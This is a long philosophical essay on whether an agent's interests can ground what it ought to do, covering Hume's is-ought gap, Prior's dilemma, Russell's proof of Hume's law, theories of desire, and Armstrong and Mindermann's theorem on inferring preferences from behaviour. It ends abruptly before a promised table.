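# Deriving "ought" from an agent's interests: the argument, its premises and the objections

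## What is the argument from interests to oughts, and what do its terms mean?

Many arguments in ethics start from facts about an agent, such as what it does, wants or needs, and end with a claim about what that agent ought to do. An agent is anything that acts, and in most of the literature it is a person. These arguments appeal to people because observation can settle many questions about behaviour and needs, while people still disagree about what anyone ought to do. A reliable way to derive oughts from facts would help to end those disagreements. Philosophers have disputed since the eighteenth century whether there is one.

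In its simplest form the argument has five lines, where E is some outcome and M some action:

1. The agent's behaviour tends towards E.
2. What its behaviour tends towards is an interest of the agent.
3. Doing M is necessary for E.
4. If E is an agent's interest and M is necessary for E, the agent ought to do M.
5. So the agent ought to do M.

Lines 1 and 3 look like ordinary facts. An observer can check line 1 by watching the agent, and line 3 by finding out what causes what. Line 2 goes from behaviour to interests, and line 4 from interests to an ought. Line 4 is a bridge premise, which means it links a descriptive claim to a normative one (a claim about what is good, required or supported by reasons). Line 2 is a bridge premise only if "interest" means what is good for the agent. If it means only what the agent pursues, line 2 is closer to a definition.

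The argument is valid, meaning that its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. A valid argument can still have false premises, so it establishes its conclusion only if it is also sound, meaning that it is valid and all its premises are true. Because the argument is valid, anyone who rejects line 5 has to reject at least one of the four lines above it, usually line 2 or line 4.

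### Three senses of "interest"

Ana smokes every day. She wants to live to see her grandchildren, and she will do so only if she stops smoking.

Suppose that E is a steady supply of nicotine. Ana's behaviour tends towards E, and buying cigarettes is necessary for it, so the argument's conclusion is that she ought to buy cigarettes, which is bad advice. Suppose instead that E is seeing her grandchildren. Stopping smoking is necessary for that, so the conclusion is that she ought to stop, which is good advice and what her doctor would say. But line 1 is now false, because smoking every day tends away from E.

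The trouble is that "interest" can mean what an agent pursues, what it wants, or what is good for it. Ana pursues cigarettes and wants one most mornings, but she also wants to see her grandchildren. What is good for her may differ from what she pursues or wants. Kant points out in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* that someone who wills a long life has no guarantee that it would not be a long misery. Ana might live to see her grandchildren but spend the extra years in constant pain. A lung scan might be very good for her even though she has never heard of one and so neither wants nor pursues it.

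Other writers use different cases to separate these notions. The British philosopher Philippa Foot's *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* distinguishes what a person wants from what he feels inclined to do. Foot remarks that anyone who wants to be a decent philosopher has to overcome a disinclination to get up in the morning. She also distinguishes wants from advantage, since a man may want more than anything to help other people. The philosopher Catherine Wilson, who writes as an "Enquirer" examining her own beliefs, notices that being cold and wet on a rafting trip can be better for her than being warm and dry at home. She also would not think it in her interest to be attached for life to a machine that stimulated the pleasure centres of her brain, though she allows that other people may disagree.

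The argument is valid only if "interest" keeps the same meaning from line 2 to line 4. If it means what the agent pursues, line 2 is true by definition, but line 4 then implies that people ought to take the means to whatever they pursue, including cigarettes. If it means what is good for the agent, line 4 is much more plausible, but line 2 is false of Ana. Someone who reads line 2 in the first sense and line 4 in the second will find both believable, but the argument is then invalid.

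### Hume's request

The classic statement of the difficulty is a paragraph by David Hume, at the end of the opening section of Book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume had just argued that vice is not a matter of fact that the understanding can discover. If you examine a wilful murder from every side, he wrote, you find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but you don't find the vice until you look inside yourself and find a sentiment of disapproval. He then observed that writers on morality begin by proving that God exists, or by remarking on human affairs, in sentences that use "is" and "is not". They then switch suddenly to sentences that all contain an "ought" or an "ought not".

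Hume thought this change from "is" to "ought" was easy to miss but very important, because the new word "expresses some new relation or affirmation". He asked authors to point out and explain this relation, and to justify deducing it from quite different relations, a deduction that seemed inconceivable to him.

Hume asked for an explanation and strongly doubted that anyone could supply it. "Hume's law" now refers to a stronger thesis, that no set of purely descriptive premises entails a normative conclusion. Whether logic supports that thesis is a separate question. The five-line argument is better in one respect than the books Hume complained about, because it introduces its "ought" explicitly at line 4. But it still gives no reason to believe line 4, which Hume also wanted.

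### Rules, ends and reasons

Any such explanation has to say what kind of ought it concerns. A reason here is a consideration that counts in favour of an action and can be outweighed. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe deliberation as weighing such considerations for and against the actions open to a person. Baker, in *The Varieties of Normativity*, gives an everyday example: the fact that you would get more done counts in favour of continuing to work, the fact that napping is pleasant counts in favour of a nap, and neither fact need be decisive. Likewise, Ana's enjoyment of a cigarette may be a genuine reason to smoke, even though the reasons against smoking outweigh it.

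Many ought-sentences are true regardless of reasons of this sort. "To mate in two, you ought to move the queen" is true or false depending on the position on the board. The ought here is end-relative, meaning that it expresses only what a given end requires. A father who is letting his small daughter win can agree with the sentence and leave his queen where it is without making a mistake. If he asks himself whether he ought to be trying to win at all, he is asking about an authoritative ought, one that settles what he really has reason to do and not merely what some rule or end requires.

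Baker draws a similar contrast between "formal" and "authoritative" normativity. Any standard that people can meet or fall short of is formally normative, such as the rules of chess, an old code of honour or the judging criteria of the Miss America pageant. A person can ignore these standards without making a mistake, whereas ignoring the requirements of morality, prudence or reason is at least arguably a mistake. Baker concedes that such descriptions, including the one that authoritative norms "really tell you what to do", evoke the contrast without defining it. He also gives reasons to doubt that authoritative normativity exists. An argument for an authoritative ought therefore needs more defence than an argument for a merely formal one.

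Etiquette is the other stock example, and it is more disputed than chess. A rule of etiquette says that one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, and Foot points out that the rule still applies to someone who sensibly decides to ignore it. Similarly, a club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room need not take it back on learning that the member resigns tomorrow and would enjoy the scandal. Yet Foot wrote in a 1972 article that considerations of etiquette do not have "any automatic reason-giving force" (quoted in Hauptli (2013), *Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives"*). Dorsey (2025), in *Doing What's Done*, disagrees. He has reason to hold his applause until the end of a piece at a classical recital, but no reason to keep quiet after a Sonny Rollins solo. The best explanation he can find is that applauding before the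 end is rude at the recital and polite after the solo. He thinks this reason need not depend on morality or anything else beyond etiquette. Even if Dorsey is right, a reason to hold one's applause has to be weighed against other reasons, so the rule alone does not settle what to do.

This contrast is easy to lose track of in an actual argument. Wilson's Enquirer begins with facts about her body: she cannot survive more than a few hours above 45°C or below 0°C without special equipment, more than a few days without water, or more than a month without food. She infers that temperate conditions, food and water are generally good for her, and therefore that she ought to do certain things, such as eat and drink from time to time. When faced with exceptions, she explains that she will mostly need to do these things "for the sake of my own survival and welfare". Read that way, her oughts are end-relative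 and hard to dispute. She then imagines an objector who says that the universe might be better off without her, and replies that this would not defeat her claim to know what is in her own interest. She is right, but the objector can accept that she knows this and still ask whether her interest settles what she ought to do once everything else is considered.

### Kant's two kinds of imperative

Kant drew the best-known division among oughts. For him, an imperative is the formula of a command of reason, and every imperative contains an "ought". A hypothetical imperative presents an action as necessary for something else that one wills, while a categorical imperative presents it as necessary in itself. The end of a hypothetical imperative need not be good. Kant says that a physician's precepts for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing him are of equal worth as precepts, because each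 serves its aim perfectly. He adds that we can always "be rid of the precept if we give up the aim". If Ana stops caring whether she lives to see her grandchildren, the ought that depended on that aim no longer applies to her.

Kant held that all human beings aim at happiness by natural necessity, so an imperative of prudence rests on an end that can safely be presupposed in everyone. He still thought prudence could offer only counsels, not commands, because nobody can say with certainty what would make them truly happy. These counsels, about diet or frugality for instance, recommend what experience shows to promote welfare on average. On this view, "Stop smoking, for the sake of your happiness" is sound advice to Ana but still a hypothetical imperative.

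For Kant, willing an end requires an active choice or commitment, and having a desire is not enough, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*. "If you want pastrami, try the corner deli" is therefore not a hypothetical imperative in Kant's sense, since it is not irrational to leave a desire unsatisfied. If Ana wants to see her grandchildren but has never made it her end, something she is actually trying to bring about, Kant's imperative does not yet apply to her.

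Baker and Foot both give reasons not to equate hypothetical oughts with end-relative ones, or categorical oughts with authoritative ones. The rules of chess and etiquette apply to people whatever they care about, so they are categorical in form, but hardly anyone thinks they are authoritative. Foot poses a dilemma for those who think that every moral "should" brings a reason with it. Either people can create reasons by making up any silly rules and attaching an unconditional "should", or an unconditional "should" does not by itself imply a reason, and those who think the moral one does must explain why. (Foot later rejected her comparison of morality with etiquette, according to a teaching guide, Women in Parenthesis' *Philippa Foot Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (2021).) An ought might also depend on what the agent desires and still be authoritative, as it would be if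 all reasons came from desires, so Ana's ought is not weak merely because it is hypothetical.

### Two meanings of "derive"

The word "derive" is also ambiguous in disputes about deriving an ought from an interest. It can mean proving a conclusion by valid steps from true premises, in which case the proof doesn't depend on what its readers care about. It can also mean giving an argument that no one with the interest in question can consistently reject, in which case the argument applies only to people who have that interest.

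The long dispute over the American writer Sam Harris is about whether an ought can be derived from an is. Harris claimed in a TED talk that science can tell us what to value, because values are facts about the well-being of conscious creatures. The physicist Sean Carroll replied on his blog, Preposterous Universe, in *The Moral Equivalent of the Parallel Postulate* (2010), that Hume was right and that Harris had slipped morality into what began as description. In a remark quoted on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, Carroll compared deriving an ought from an is to trying to reach an odd number by adding even numbers, where you know there is a mistake without checking the sums. Harris complained that people treat the is–ought distinction as an immovable object.

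The forum post *Sam Harris's Argument for Objective Morality* gives the opening steps of an argument that Harris apparently made on Twitter, taken from a secondary source because the tweets are gone. The argument starts from the assumption that the universe contains only facts and no oughts. Among the facts are conscious minds, which can have a vast range of experiences. Many of these experiences are awful, and not just by convention or personal bias, as putting a hand on a hot stove would show. Minds are also natural phenomena.

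This has a problem as the start of a proof. If "awful" only describes how an experience feels, no ought follows without another premise, and if it already means "to be avoided", the proof assumes the ought it is meant to derive. But someone whose hand is on a hot stove doesn't need a premise about avoiding pain, because aversion moves the hand, and an aversion is not a premise. Similarly, a friend can tell Ana that she will see her grandchildren only if she stops smoking, and Ana can throw her cigarettes away without being told that she ought to. So Carroll is right about proof, but Harris has a point about how facts persuade people who already care about well-being.

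This sort of persuasion does not work on everyone. In a conversation with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Harris agreed that there could be a mind built to care about paperclips and not about the flourishing of sentient beings, which no number of facts about human good would persuade. Persuasion can also fail with people who do have the interest. Ana may believe everything her friend tells her, still want to see her grandchildren, and light another cigarette. Calling her inconsistent relies on a rule that people should take the necessary means to their ends, and that rule is not among the facts about cigarettes or lungs. So even if lines 1 and 3 are certain, they do not settle whether she ought to quit. What must be added to them to reach an ought, and how strong would that ought be?

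## Does logic allow an ought to follow from facts alone?

If Hume's law is true, whatever Ana's friend adds to the facts about cigarettes and lungs to reach "she ought to quit" must be normative. The traditional case for the law is that the conclusion of a valid argument cannot contain anything that its premises lack. This is correct for the logic of Hume's day. Pigden (1989) points out in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* that Hume probably had syllogisms in mind, such as "All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; so Socrates is mortal". Every term in the conclusion of a valid syllogism also appears in a premise, so a syllogism without an "ought" in its premises has none in its conclusion. But modern logic recognises many other valid arguments, and in some of them the conclusion contains words that the premises lack.

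### Prior's dilemma

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior defended Hume's law in a book of 1949 and later changed his mind. Prior (1960), in *The autonomy of ethics*, attacked the law with examples like this one:

- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- So either all New Zealanders ought to be shot or tea-drinking is common in England.

The argument is valid, because an "either … or" sentence is true whenever one of its halves is true. If its conclusion is a moral claim, Hume's law is false. A defender of the law might reply that it isn't one, since nobody could act on it. But then there is a second argument:

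- Either all New Zealanders ought to be shot or tea-drinking is common in England.
- Tea-drinking is not common in England.
- So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This argument is also valid, and its conclusion is plainly a moral claim. If the "either … or" sentence is not moral, neither premise is moral, so Hume's law is false in this case too.

Some logicians reject the form of inference in the second argument, but that is not enough to save the law. Lloyd Humberstone gives a variant without it in *A Farewell to Fragility* (2024). He assumes only that the denial of a non-moral sentence is also non-moral. If the "either … or" sentence is non-moral, then so is its denial, which entails that it is not the case that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. That conclusion must be non-moral too, or the law already fails. Its denial is then also non-moral, and it entails that all New Zealanders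 ought to be shot.

George Mavrodes found a different sort of counterexample in 1964, which the logician Gillian Russell discusses in *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022). Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can": if someone ought to do something, she is able to do it. Equivalently, if she is unable to do it, it is not the case that she ought to. Ana cannot undo the years she has already smoked, so it is not the case that she ought to undo them. A fact about what Ana is able to do thus seems to entail a conclusion about what she ought to do.

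One might answer that denying an ought is not making a normative claim. Russell replies that the same assumptions support arguments without any "not" in them, such as the one from "it is necessary that p" to "it is permissible that p".

### Three repairs and what they cost

Nobody would use an argument like Prior's to justify a real duty. J. M. Shorter complained in 1961 that Prior's arguments were useless to anyone deciding what to do. But defenders of Hume's law still had to explain exactly what was wrong with them, preferably in terms precise enough to support a proof.

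Pigden observes that the premise that tea-drinking is common in England entails many other things in the same way, such as that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. He calls an expression in the conclusion of a valid argument vacuous if replacing it with any other expression of the same grammatical type would leave the argument valid. He then proves that a non-logical expression can occur non-vacuously in the conclusion only if it also occurs in a premise.

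To prove this, suppose that "hedgehog" occurs in the conclusion of a valid argument but in none of its premises. Then we can give the word any meaning we like without affecting whether the premises are true. If some new meaning made the conclusion false while the premises were true, the argument would not have been valid. So the argument stays valid if we replace "hedgehog" with any other word of its type. The same reasoning applies to "ought". Facts alone entail a conclusion containing "ought" only if the argument would stay valid when we replaced "ought" with "ought not" or anything else of its type. Prior's second argument is no exception, because "ought" already occurs in one of its premises.

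On Pigden's account, ethics is logically no more independent of the facts than the study of hedgehogs is, and he is happy with that. The real problem is that his proof treats "ought" as an ordinary word like "hedgehog", whose meaning may vary, rather than as a logical word like "and" or "not", whose meaning stays fixed. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with "ought" and "may", treats "ought" as a logical word, so Pigden has to deny that deontic logic is really logic.

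Pigden has independent reasons for denying it. The standard system implies that it ought to be the case that either it is raining or it isn't, which he thinks absurd. He also rejects "ought implies can" as a law of logic. Luther believed that every human act is necessary, because God necessarily foreknows everything, and that God's law forbids some of those acts. Luther may have been wrong, but according to Pigden he was not contradicting himself. If Pigden is right, Mavrodes's argument is not formally valid. Russell thinks this notion of logic is too narrow for the dispute, since people who believe Hume's law would not say that "possibly p" fails to follow from "p".

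Gerhard Schurz's book *The Is-Ought Problem* (1997) accepts deontic logic and repairs the law within it. As Pigden's review of the book explains, Schurz calls a conclusion "ought-irrelevant" if it still follows when what comes after "ought" is replaced with anything else. For example, if tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either it is common or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, and equally that either it is common or all New Zealanders ought *not* to be shot. Schurz proved, for a very large family of logics that contain both "ought" and "necessarily", that purely descriptive premises entail only ought-irrelevant conclusions about what ought to be.

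He also considered a weaker law, which forbids only purely normative conclusions, not mixed ones like Prior's. It holds in some of these logics and fails in others. Pavlovic, in *Is, Ought, and Cut*, has since proved a version of it for a range of deontic logics, with an exception for trivial cases.

Schurz's main theorem does not cover logics that include what he calls bridge principles, which are bridge premises treated as laws of logic. "Ought implies can" is one of them, so he has to treat Mavrodes's argument separately. He also has to start from a list of normative words, and Russell objects that the two sides in this debate often disagree about which words belong on it.

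Restall and Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, did not use a list. They noticed that Prior's trick also works against principles that few people doubt, such as the principle that no conclusion about the future follows from premises about the past. Pigden (2025), in a review of Russell's later book *Barriers to Entailment*, gives an example. The philosopher G. E. Moore belonged to a Cambridge society called the Apostles. It follows that either Moore was an Apostle or billions will die in a climate catastrophe. No one takes this to show that logic can predict the climate from Moore's membership. Restall and Russell wanted a single repair for all these principles.

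Their repair classifies sentences by changing which possible situations count as morally satisfactory while keeping the facts the same. A sentence is descriptive if no such change can make it go from true to false. It is normative if, whenever it is true, some change of this kind, or some addition to the range of possible situations, would make it false. Prior's "either … or" sentence is neither, because no change in morality can make it false where tea-drinking is common, but some changes can where tea-drinking is rare. Prior's dilemma assumed that the sentence had to be descriptive or normative, so the dilemma no longer arises.

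Peter Vranas replied in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"* (2010) that this leaves too many sentences unclassified, such as "If Jane is a citizen, she ought to vote" and "Every citizen ought to vote". Both are typical moral claims, but neither is normative on the 2010 definition, so the repaired law does not forbid deriving them from facts. This is a serious gap for the argument about Ana, because line 4 also has the form "if such-and-such is the case, she ought to do M", and the law would not forbid deriving it from facts either. Vranas also showed that the law fails outright in a language with a word for "necessarily", because "A is necessary" then entails "A is obligatory".

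### Russell's proof

Russell's later proof meets both objections. It uses models, which are simplified pictures of how things might be. Each model has four parts:

- a set W of possible worlds, each a complete way that things could be;
- one member of W, written @, which is the actual world;
- a set S of "superb" worlds, which contains at least one member of W, and in which everything is as it ought to be;
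- an assignment of "true" or "false" to each basic sentence at each world.

"It is necessary that p" is true if p is true at every world in W. "It ought to be that p" is true if p is true at every superb world, and "it is permissible that p" is true if p is true at at least one superb world. An argument is valid if, in every model where all its premises are true at the actual world, its conclusion is true there too.

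Two models are S-shifts of each other if they differ at most in which worlds are superb. Both have the same facts and the same range of possibilities. Russell calls a sentence normative if it is true in some model and false in an S-shift of that model. This test does not depend on vocabulary. "Either it ought to be that p or it is not the case that it ought to be that p" contains "ought" twice, but it is not normative, because no shift can make it false.

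Under the 2010 definition, a normative sentence had to be falsifiable in this way in every model where it was true. The new definition requires this in at least one such model. Humberstone compares the difference to that between a fragile vase and one that merely could break. Both "Every citizen ought to vote" and Prior's "either … or" sentence pass the new test.

Under the theorem, a non-normative set of premises does not entail a normative conclusion unless the conclusion is true in every S-shift of every model in which the premises are true.

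To prove it, suppose that the "unless" clause does not apply. Then all the premises are true in some model, and the conclusion is false in an S-shift of that model. Because the premises are non-normative, the shift cannot make them false. The shifted model therefore has true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is invalid.

Russell arrived at the "unless" clause by thinking about the word "I", not by looking for a way to excuse awkward cases. She adapts David Lewis's story about two gods, one living on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest. Each knows every truth that one can state without words like "I" and "here". Neither can deduce "I am the god on the tallest mountain", because that sentence is true when one of them says it and false when the other does. But if all gods live on mountains, each can deduce "if I am a god, I live on a mountain". Changing the speaker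 could not make this conclusion false, so the usual reason for thinking the inference must fail does not apply. Russell's clause exempts the corresponding cases for "ought".

Prior's first argument is one of the exempt cases. Given that tea-drinking is common, no choice of superb worlds can make the "either … or" sentence false. His second argument needs no exemption, because its premises are normative when taken together. If tea-drinking is rare, and all New Zealanders are shot in every superb world but not in the actual one, both premises are true. Adding the actual world to the superb ones then makes the first premise false. Mavrodes's argument is also exempt, because if p is true at no world, no choice of superb worlds can include one where p is true.

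Pigden, who has proposed a rival repair of Hume's law, calls Russell's book "brilliant", accepts that her version of the law is provably true, and leaves his criticisms for another occasion. Humberstone also admires the book but doubts that it answers Prior. He objects that Russell classifies an argument's premises as a set, whereas Prior asked about each sentence separately. He thinks she has conceded Prior's point, that no division of sentences into moral and non-moral will make Hume's law true as it stands, and has then proved a different claim.

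He is right about the concession. By Russell's definitions, "tea-drinking is common in England" is non-normative, Prior's "either … or" sentence is normative, and the first entails the second. His complaint about sets is less damaging. If no shift can make any individual premise false, no shift can make the whole set false, so her theorem also applies to premises classified one at a time. In any case, Brown argues in *Two Versions of Hume's Law* that a law about individual premises is either false or trivial.

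### Ana in two worlds

Let E be "Ana lives to see her grandchildren" and M be "Ana gives up smoking". A model with two worlds is enough to test her argument. Ana wants E in both worlds. In the actual world, she goes on smoking and does not live to see her grandchildren, so E and M are both false. In the other world, E and M are both true.

The factual premises are "she wants E" and "E requires M". The first is true at the actual world. The second means that no world contains E without M, and it is true because the only world with E also has M. Suppose that the actual world is the only superb one. "It ought to be that M" is then false, since M is false at that world. The premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid.

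The proof needs only a logically possible model, so it holds even though a morality on which Ana ought to smoke herself to death would be strange. We can rule the model out only by making a normative claim, that things ought not to be that way.

The argument becomes valid if we add the premise "if she wants E, it ought to be that E". She does want E, so it ought to be that E, which means E is true at every superb world. No world has E without M, so M is also true at every superb world, and therefore it ought to be that M. The table gives the truth value of each sentence under two choices of superb world.

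| Sentence | Only the actual world is superb | Only the other world is superb |
|---|---|---|
| She wants E | true | true |
| E requires M | true | true |
| It ought to be that M | false | true |
| If she wants E, it ought to be that E | false | true |
| If she wants E and E requires M, it ought to be that M | false | true |

The first two sentences have the same truth value in both columns, as expected of factual claims. The added premise changes from true to false when the superb world changes, so it is normative by Russell's test. The last row is line 4 of the five-line argument, with "interest" read as "wants", and it is normative for the same reason.

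The argument also depends on how strong a claim "E requires M" is. If it meant only that Ana does not see her grandchildren in the actual world without giving up smoking, the argument would fail even with the added premise, because there might be a superb world in which a new treatment lets her smoke and still live to see them.

The model uses "it ought to be that Ana gives up smoking" where line 5 has "Ana ought to give up smoking". Pigden is inclined to treat the "ought" in line 5 as a relation between a person and an act, which Russell's logic does not represent. But his own theorem also implies that Ana's conclusion does not follow from the factual premises alone, because "ought" is missing from those premises and is not vacuous in the conclusion.

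### Oughts that do follow from facts

Russell's logic allows some oughts to follow from facts. In Russell's models, "it ought to be that p" means that p is true at every superb world. If p is necessary, it is true at every world, including every superb one, so "it is necessary that p" entails "it ought to be that p". For example, if it is unavoidable that Ana will die one day, then it ought to be that she dies one day. It also ought to be that two and two make four. These conclusions sound false or pointless, and Vranas notes that deontic logicians disagree about whether to accept them.

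In these models, facts can entail a plain ought about a factual matter only if they also entail that what ought to happen does happen. Suppose some non-normative premises entail that Ana ought to stop smoking. We can take any model in which they are true, pick any world in it, and make that the only superb world. The premises are still true, so the conclusion must be too, and Ana therefore stops smoking at the world we picked. Since we could have picked any world, she stops smoking in all of them, so the premises also entail that she does stop.

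Pigden's review reports a similar result from Schurz, that "ought implies can" yields duties from facts only where those facts also imply that people carry out the duties. Such an ought doesn't help Ana's doctor, who advises her to stop because she might not stop.

### Links that logic does not rule out

Russell's theorem is about formal entailment. The gap it establishes between "is" and "ought" is no evidence that values are not facts, or that moral claims are neither true nor false, though people often infer this. Pigden points out that the same proof shows that claims about the future do not follow from claims about the past, and that "all" does not follow from "some", yet nobody concludes that claims about the future, or claims beginning with "all", cannot be true. Someone who believes in moral facts therefore need not deny Hume's law.

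A definition could also take us from facts to an ought. "I ought to do X" follows from "I am obliged to do X" if the two mean the same. Pigden says that such an argument has an unstated premise, the definition itself, and that once we state it, "ought" already appears in the premises. Hume's law then holds only in a rather trivial form, because the added premise is a definition, not a moral principle. If "ought" simply meant "serves the agent's interests", an argument from facts about interests could reach an ought with only that definition as an added premise. The law also does not rule out deriving an end-relative ought from facts, if such an ought merely describes what an end requires. Pigden argues on other grounds that no definition of moral words in non-moral terms is correct.

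John Searle's 1964 argument is the best-known attempt to use meaning in this way. Magnus and Mandle (2014) discuss it in *What kind of is-ought gap is there*. In Searle's example, Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars". Searle concludes that Jones ought to pay, because of what promising is. The conclusion holds only other things being equal, since Jones might have been speaking a line in a play, or Smith might intend to spend the money on atrocities. So the argument is not a formal entailment, and Russell's theorem does not apply to it.

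Facts might also necessitate oughts without formally entailing them. Many philosophers think that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other respect. If so, the non-moral facts may fix the moral ones. Pigden replies that a sentence of the form "if the non-moral facts are like this, then she ought to do that" would still not be a truth of *logic*, even if it could not have been false. *Grounding the Autonomy of Ethics* takes this as a sign that the debate has been about the wrong thesis. It holds that the important question is whether non-ethical facts fully explain ethical ones, which proofs about entailment do not settle.

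Woods and Maguire, in *Model Theory, Hume's Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory*, object that approaches based on models, including Restall and Russell's, interfere with substantive debates about the nature of the ethical. Russell's later models raise a similar worry, because they allow any non-empty set of worlds to be superb, whatever the facts are. Someone who thinks the facts about Ana's interests fix what she ought to do will say that many of these models describe impossible situations. That person can still accept the theorem, because formal validity does not depend on which models describe real possibilities, but the theorem gives them no reason to change their mind.

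Finally, premises can support a conclusion without entailing it. Magnus and Mandle imagine someone who says that we ought to go on a picnic because the weather is gorgeous. We could add the missing premise that nice weather is a reason to have a picnic, or we could accept the inference as reasonable but not deductive. They think the choice is a practical matter. Scientists constantly infer predictions from past observations, even though no set of past observations entails a prediction.

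Magnus and Mandle borrow an example from the philosopher of science John Norton. Chemists will infer the melting point of bismuth in general from one sample, but they won't do the same for wax, and they can explain why: bismuth is an element and wax is a variable mixture. Inferring "she ought to do this" from "she wants it, and this is the only way to get it" seems reasonable when Ana wants to see her grandchildren, and much less so when she wants a cigarette. The comparison suggests that Ana's friend, like anyone else who relies on this inference, would still have to explain that difference, whether the explanation is a stated premise or stays in the background.

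## Does what an agent tends to do show what its interests are?

The two-world model includes the assumption that Ana wants to see her grandchildren. In the five-line argument, a premise like that has to come from line 2, the claim that whatever an agent's behaviour tends towards is one of its interests. If "behaviour" covers everything a thing does, line 2 is false. A falling stone tends towards the ground, but reaching the ground is not one of its interests in any of the three senses.

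The forum post *‘Is’ and ‘Ought’ and Rationality* argues that natural science cannot find goals in people, any more than in a virus. It starts with simple cases, where science can tell us the density of a rock, how a virus particle will copy itself and what a bacterium will tend to do. The post treats it as metaphor when people say that a virus has the goal of copying itself, or call an inaccurate copy a mistake. A horseshoe crab has a nervous system, and a human being is far more complex again, but the post holds that complexity alone never turns a tendency into a goal.

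The post argues that wanting is not a brain state, because wanting to eat an apple implies, other things being equal, that one ought to eat it, and no brain state implies an ought. The first of these premises, however, is close to line 4 of the five-line argument. Anyone who thinks that wanting an apple leaves open whether one ought to eat it can still believe that wants are brain states. A commenter adds that scientists are not limited to studying behaviour, and could look inside a thing and find a goal that it is failing to achieve. To do that, they would need to know what a goal is, beyond a tendency.

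### What a mere tendency lacks

The most widely held view is that desires are dispositions to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) begins with the simplest version, on which an organism desires something if it is disposed to act so as to bring it about. This version counts too much as desire, since a woman with a stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter but doesn't want to. Many philosophers therefore hold that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one *believes* are likely to bring it about. In this sense, Ana can want to see her grandchildren even while she smokes, as long as she has some disposition to do what she thinks would help. A stronger craving may override that disposition.

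The revised theory has its own counterexamples. Dennis Stampe imagines a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and whose nerves make her serve that way. Her belief that she will double-fault causes the serve, but she does not want to double-fault. Some philosophers reply that a desire must have the function of producing action, and others that desire is a disposition to feel pleasure, or a way of seeing something as good. Whichever theory is right, an observer cannot tell what someone wants only from how she moves. If Ana walks to the corner shop, she may want cigarettes or milk, depending on what she thinks the shop sells.

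Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a test for when behaviour justifies talk of wants. An animal might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. We can describe this case completely by saying that one kind of stimulus triggers one kind of movement. Another animal might get food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. Its situations have in common only that it can do something in each to get food, and its movements only that they get it food. Saying that this animal wants food unites episodes that a chemical explanation would leave separate. Bennett calls this test the unity condition and thinks that thermostats fail it.

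He also allows for mistakes. An animal that catches flies may snap at a piece of bark blowing past. So the situations need only resemble ones in which food is available, and the movements need only be ones that would get food if it were available.

Bennett's test distinguishes people, who pass it, from stones, but passing it does not show that what an agent wants is good for the agent. Ana gets cigarettes from the shop, from colleagues and from old coat pockets. Her pursuit of nicotine has the kind of unity Bennett describes, and probably more of it than her pursuit of a long life.

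### Finding desires by assuming rationality

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Bennett was criticising, has a less demanding test for whether something has beliefs and desires. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) describes a strategy for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to desire, then predict that it will act on those desires in the light of those beliefs. On Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in great detail really has beliefs and desires. The strategy works to some extent even on thermostats, and on apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come.

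Dennett's fundamental rule for desires is that "we attribute the desires the system ought to have." For people, this gives a basic list of survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. The interpreter starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises that assumption downwards as needed. Attributing a harmful desire requires a special story. An interpreter who followed these rules would credit Ana with a desire to survive before watching her do anything, and would then need a story about addiction to explain why she smokes.

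This method therefore uses an "ought" well before line 4. That "ought" is not authoritative, because it is used to predict behaviour, and the strategy works as well on Kant's poisoner as on his physician. Still, the method starts from a standard of rationality and some assumptions about what is worth wanting, as well as from behaviour.

Donald Davidson made the stronger claim that nothing can have beliefs and desires unless it is largely rational. Ludwig explains in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* that, on this view, beliefs come only in patterns. We would not say that someone believes there is a gun in the desk drawer unless she also believes that guns fire bullets, that drawers open and have space in them, and much else. Likewise, to see someone as acting, we have to find a desire and a belief that make the action reasonable from her point of view. The more incoherent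 we imagine her attitudes to be, the less clear it is that she is an agent.

Psychologists have objected that people reason badly. In one well-known experiment, subjects see cards showing E, C, 5 and 4, and are asked to turn over only those needed to check that every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. Many choose the E and the 5, but the correct choice is the E and the 4. Ludwig replies that experimenters can recognise this as a mistake only because they already assume that the subjects understood the instructions and were trying to follow them. This is a fair reply, since Davidson's thesis requires people to be largely rational, not perfectly so. But for the same reason, the thesis cannot settle a particular case. If it is true, most of what Ana does makes sense in light of what she wants, but smoking could still be an exception.

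### The same conduct with opposite ends

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a theorem about what an agent's behavior reveals about its preferences if nothing is assumed about its rationality. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what people want from what they do. Some researchers hope to use these methods to give AI systems human values.

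The model has three parts. A *policy* describes what the person does in every situation. A *reward function* R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, which represents how much she wants it. A *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of her rationality, irrationality and bias. A planner and a reward function fit the person if p(R) is her actual policy.

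The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge is trivial, uses a planner that produces the given policy whatever the reward function is. The theorem means that behaviour alone can't rule out any account of what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three extreme readings that fit any policy. The table applies them to a morning when Ana smokes, and adds the reading her friends would give.

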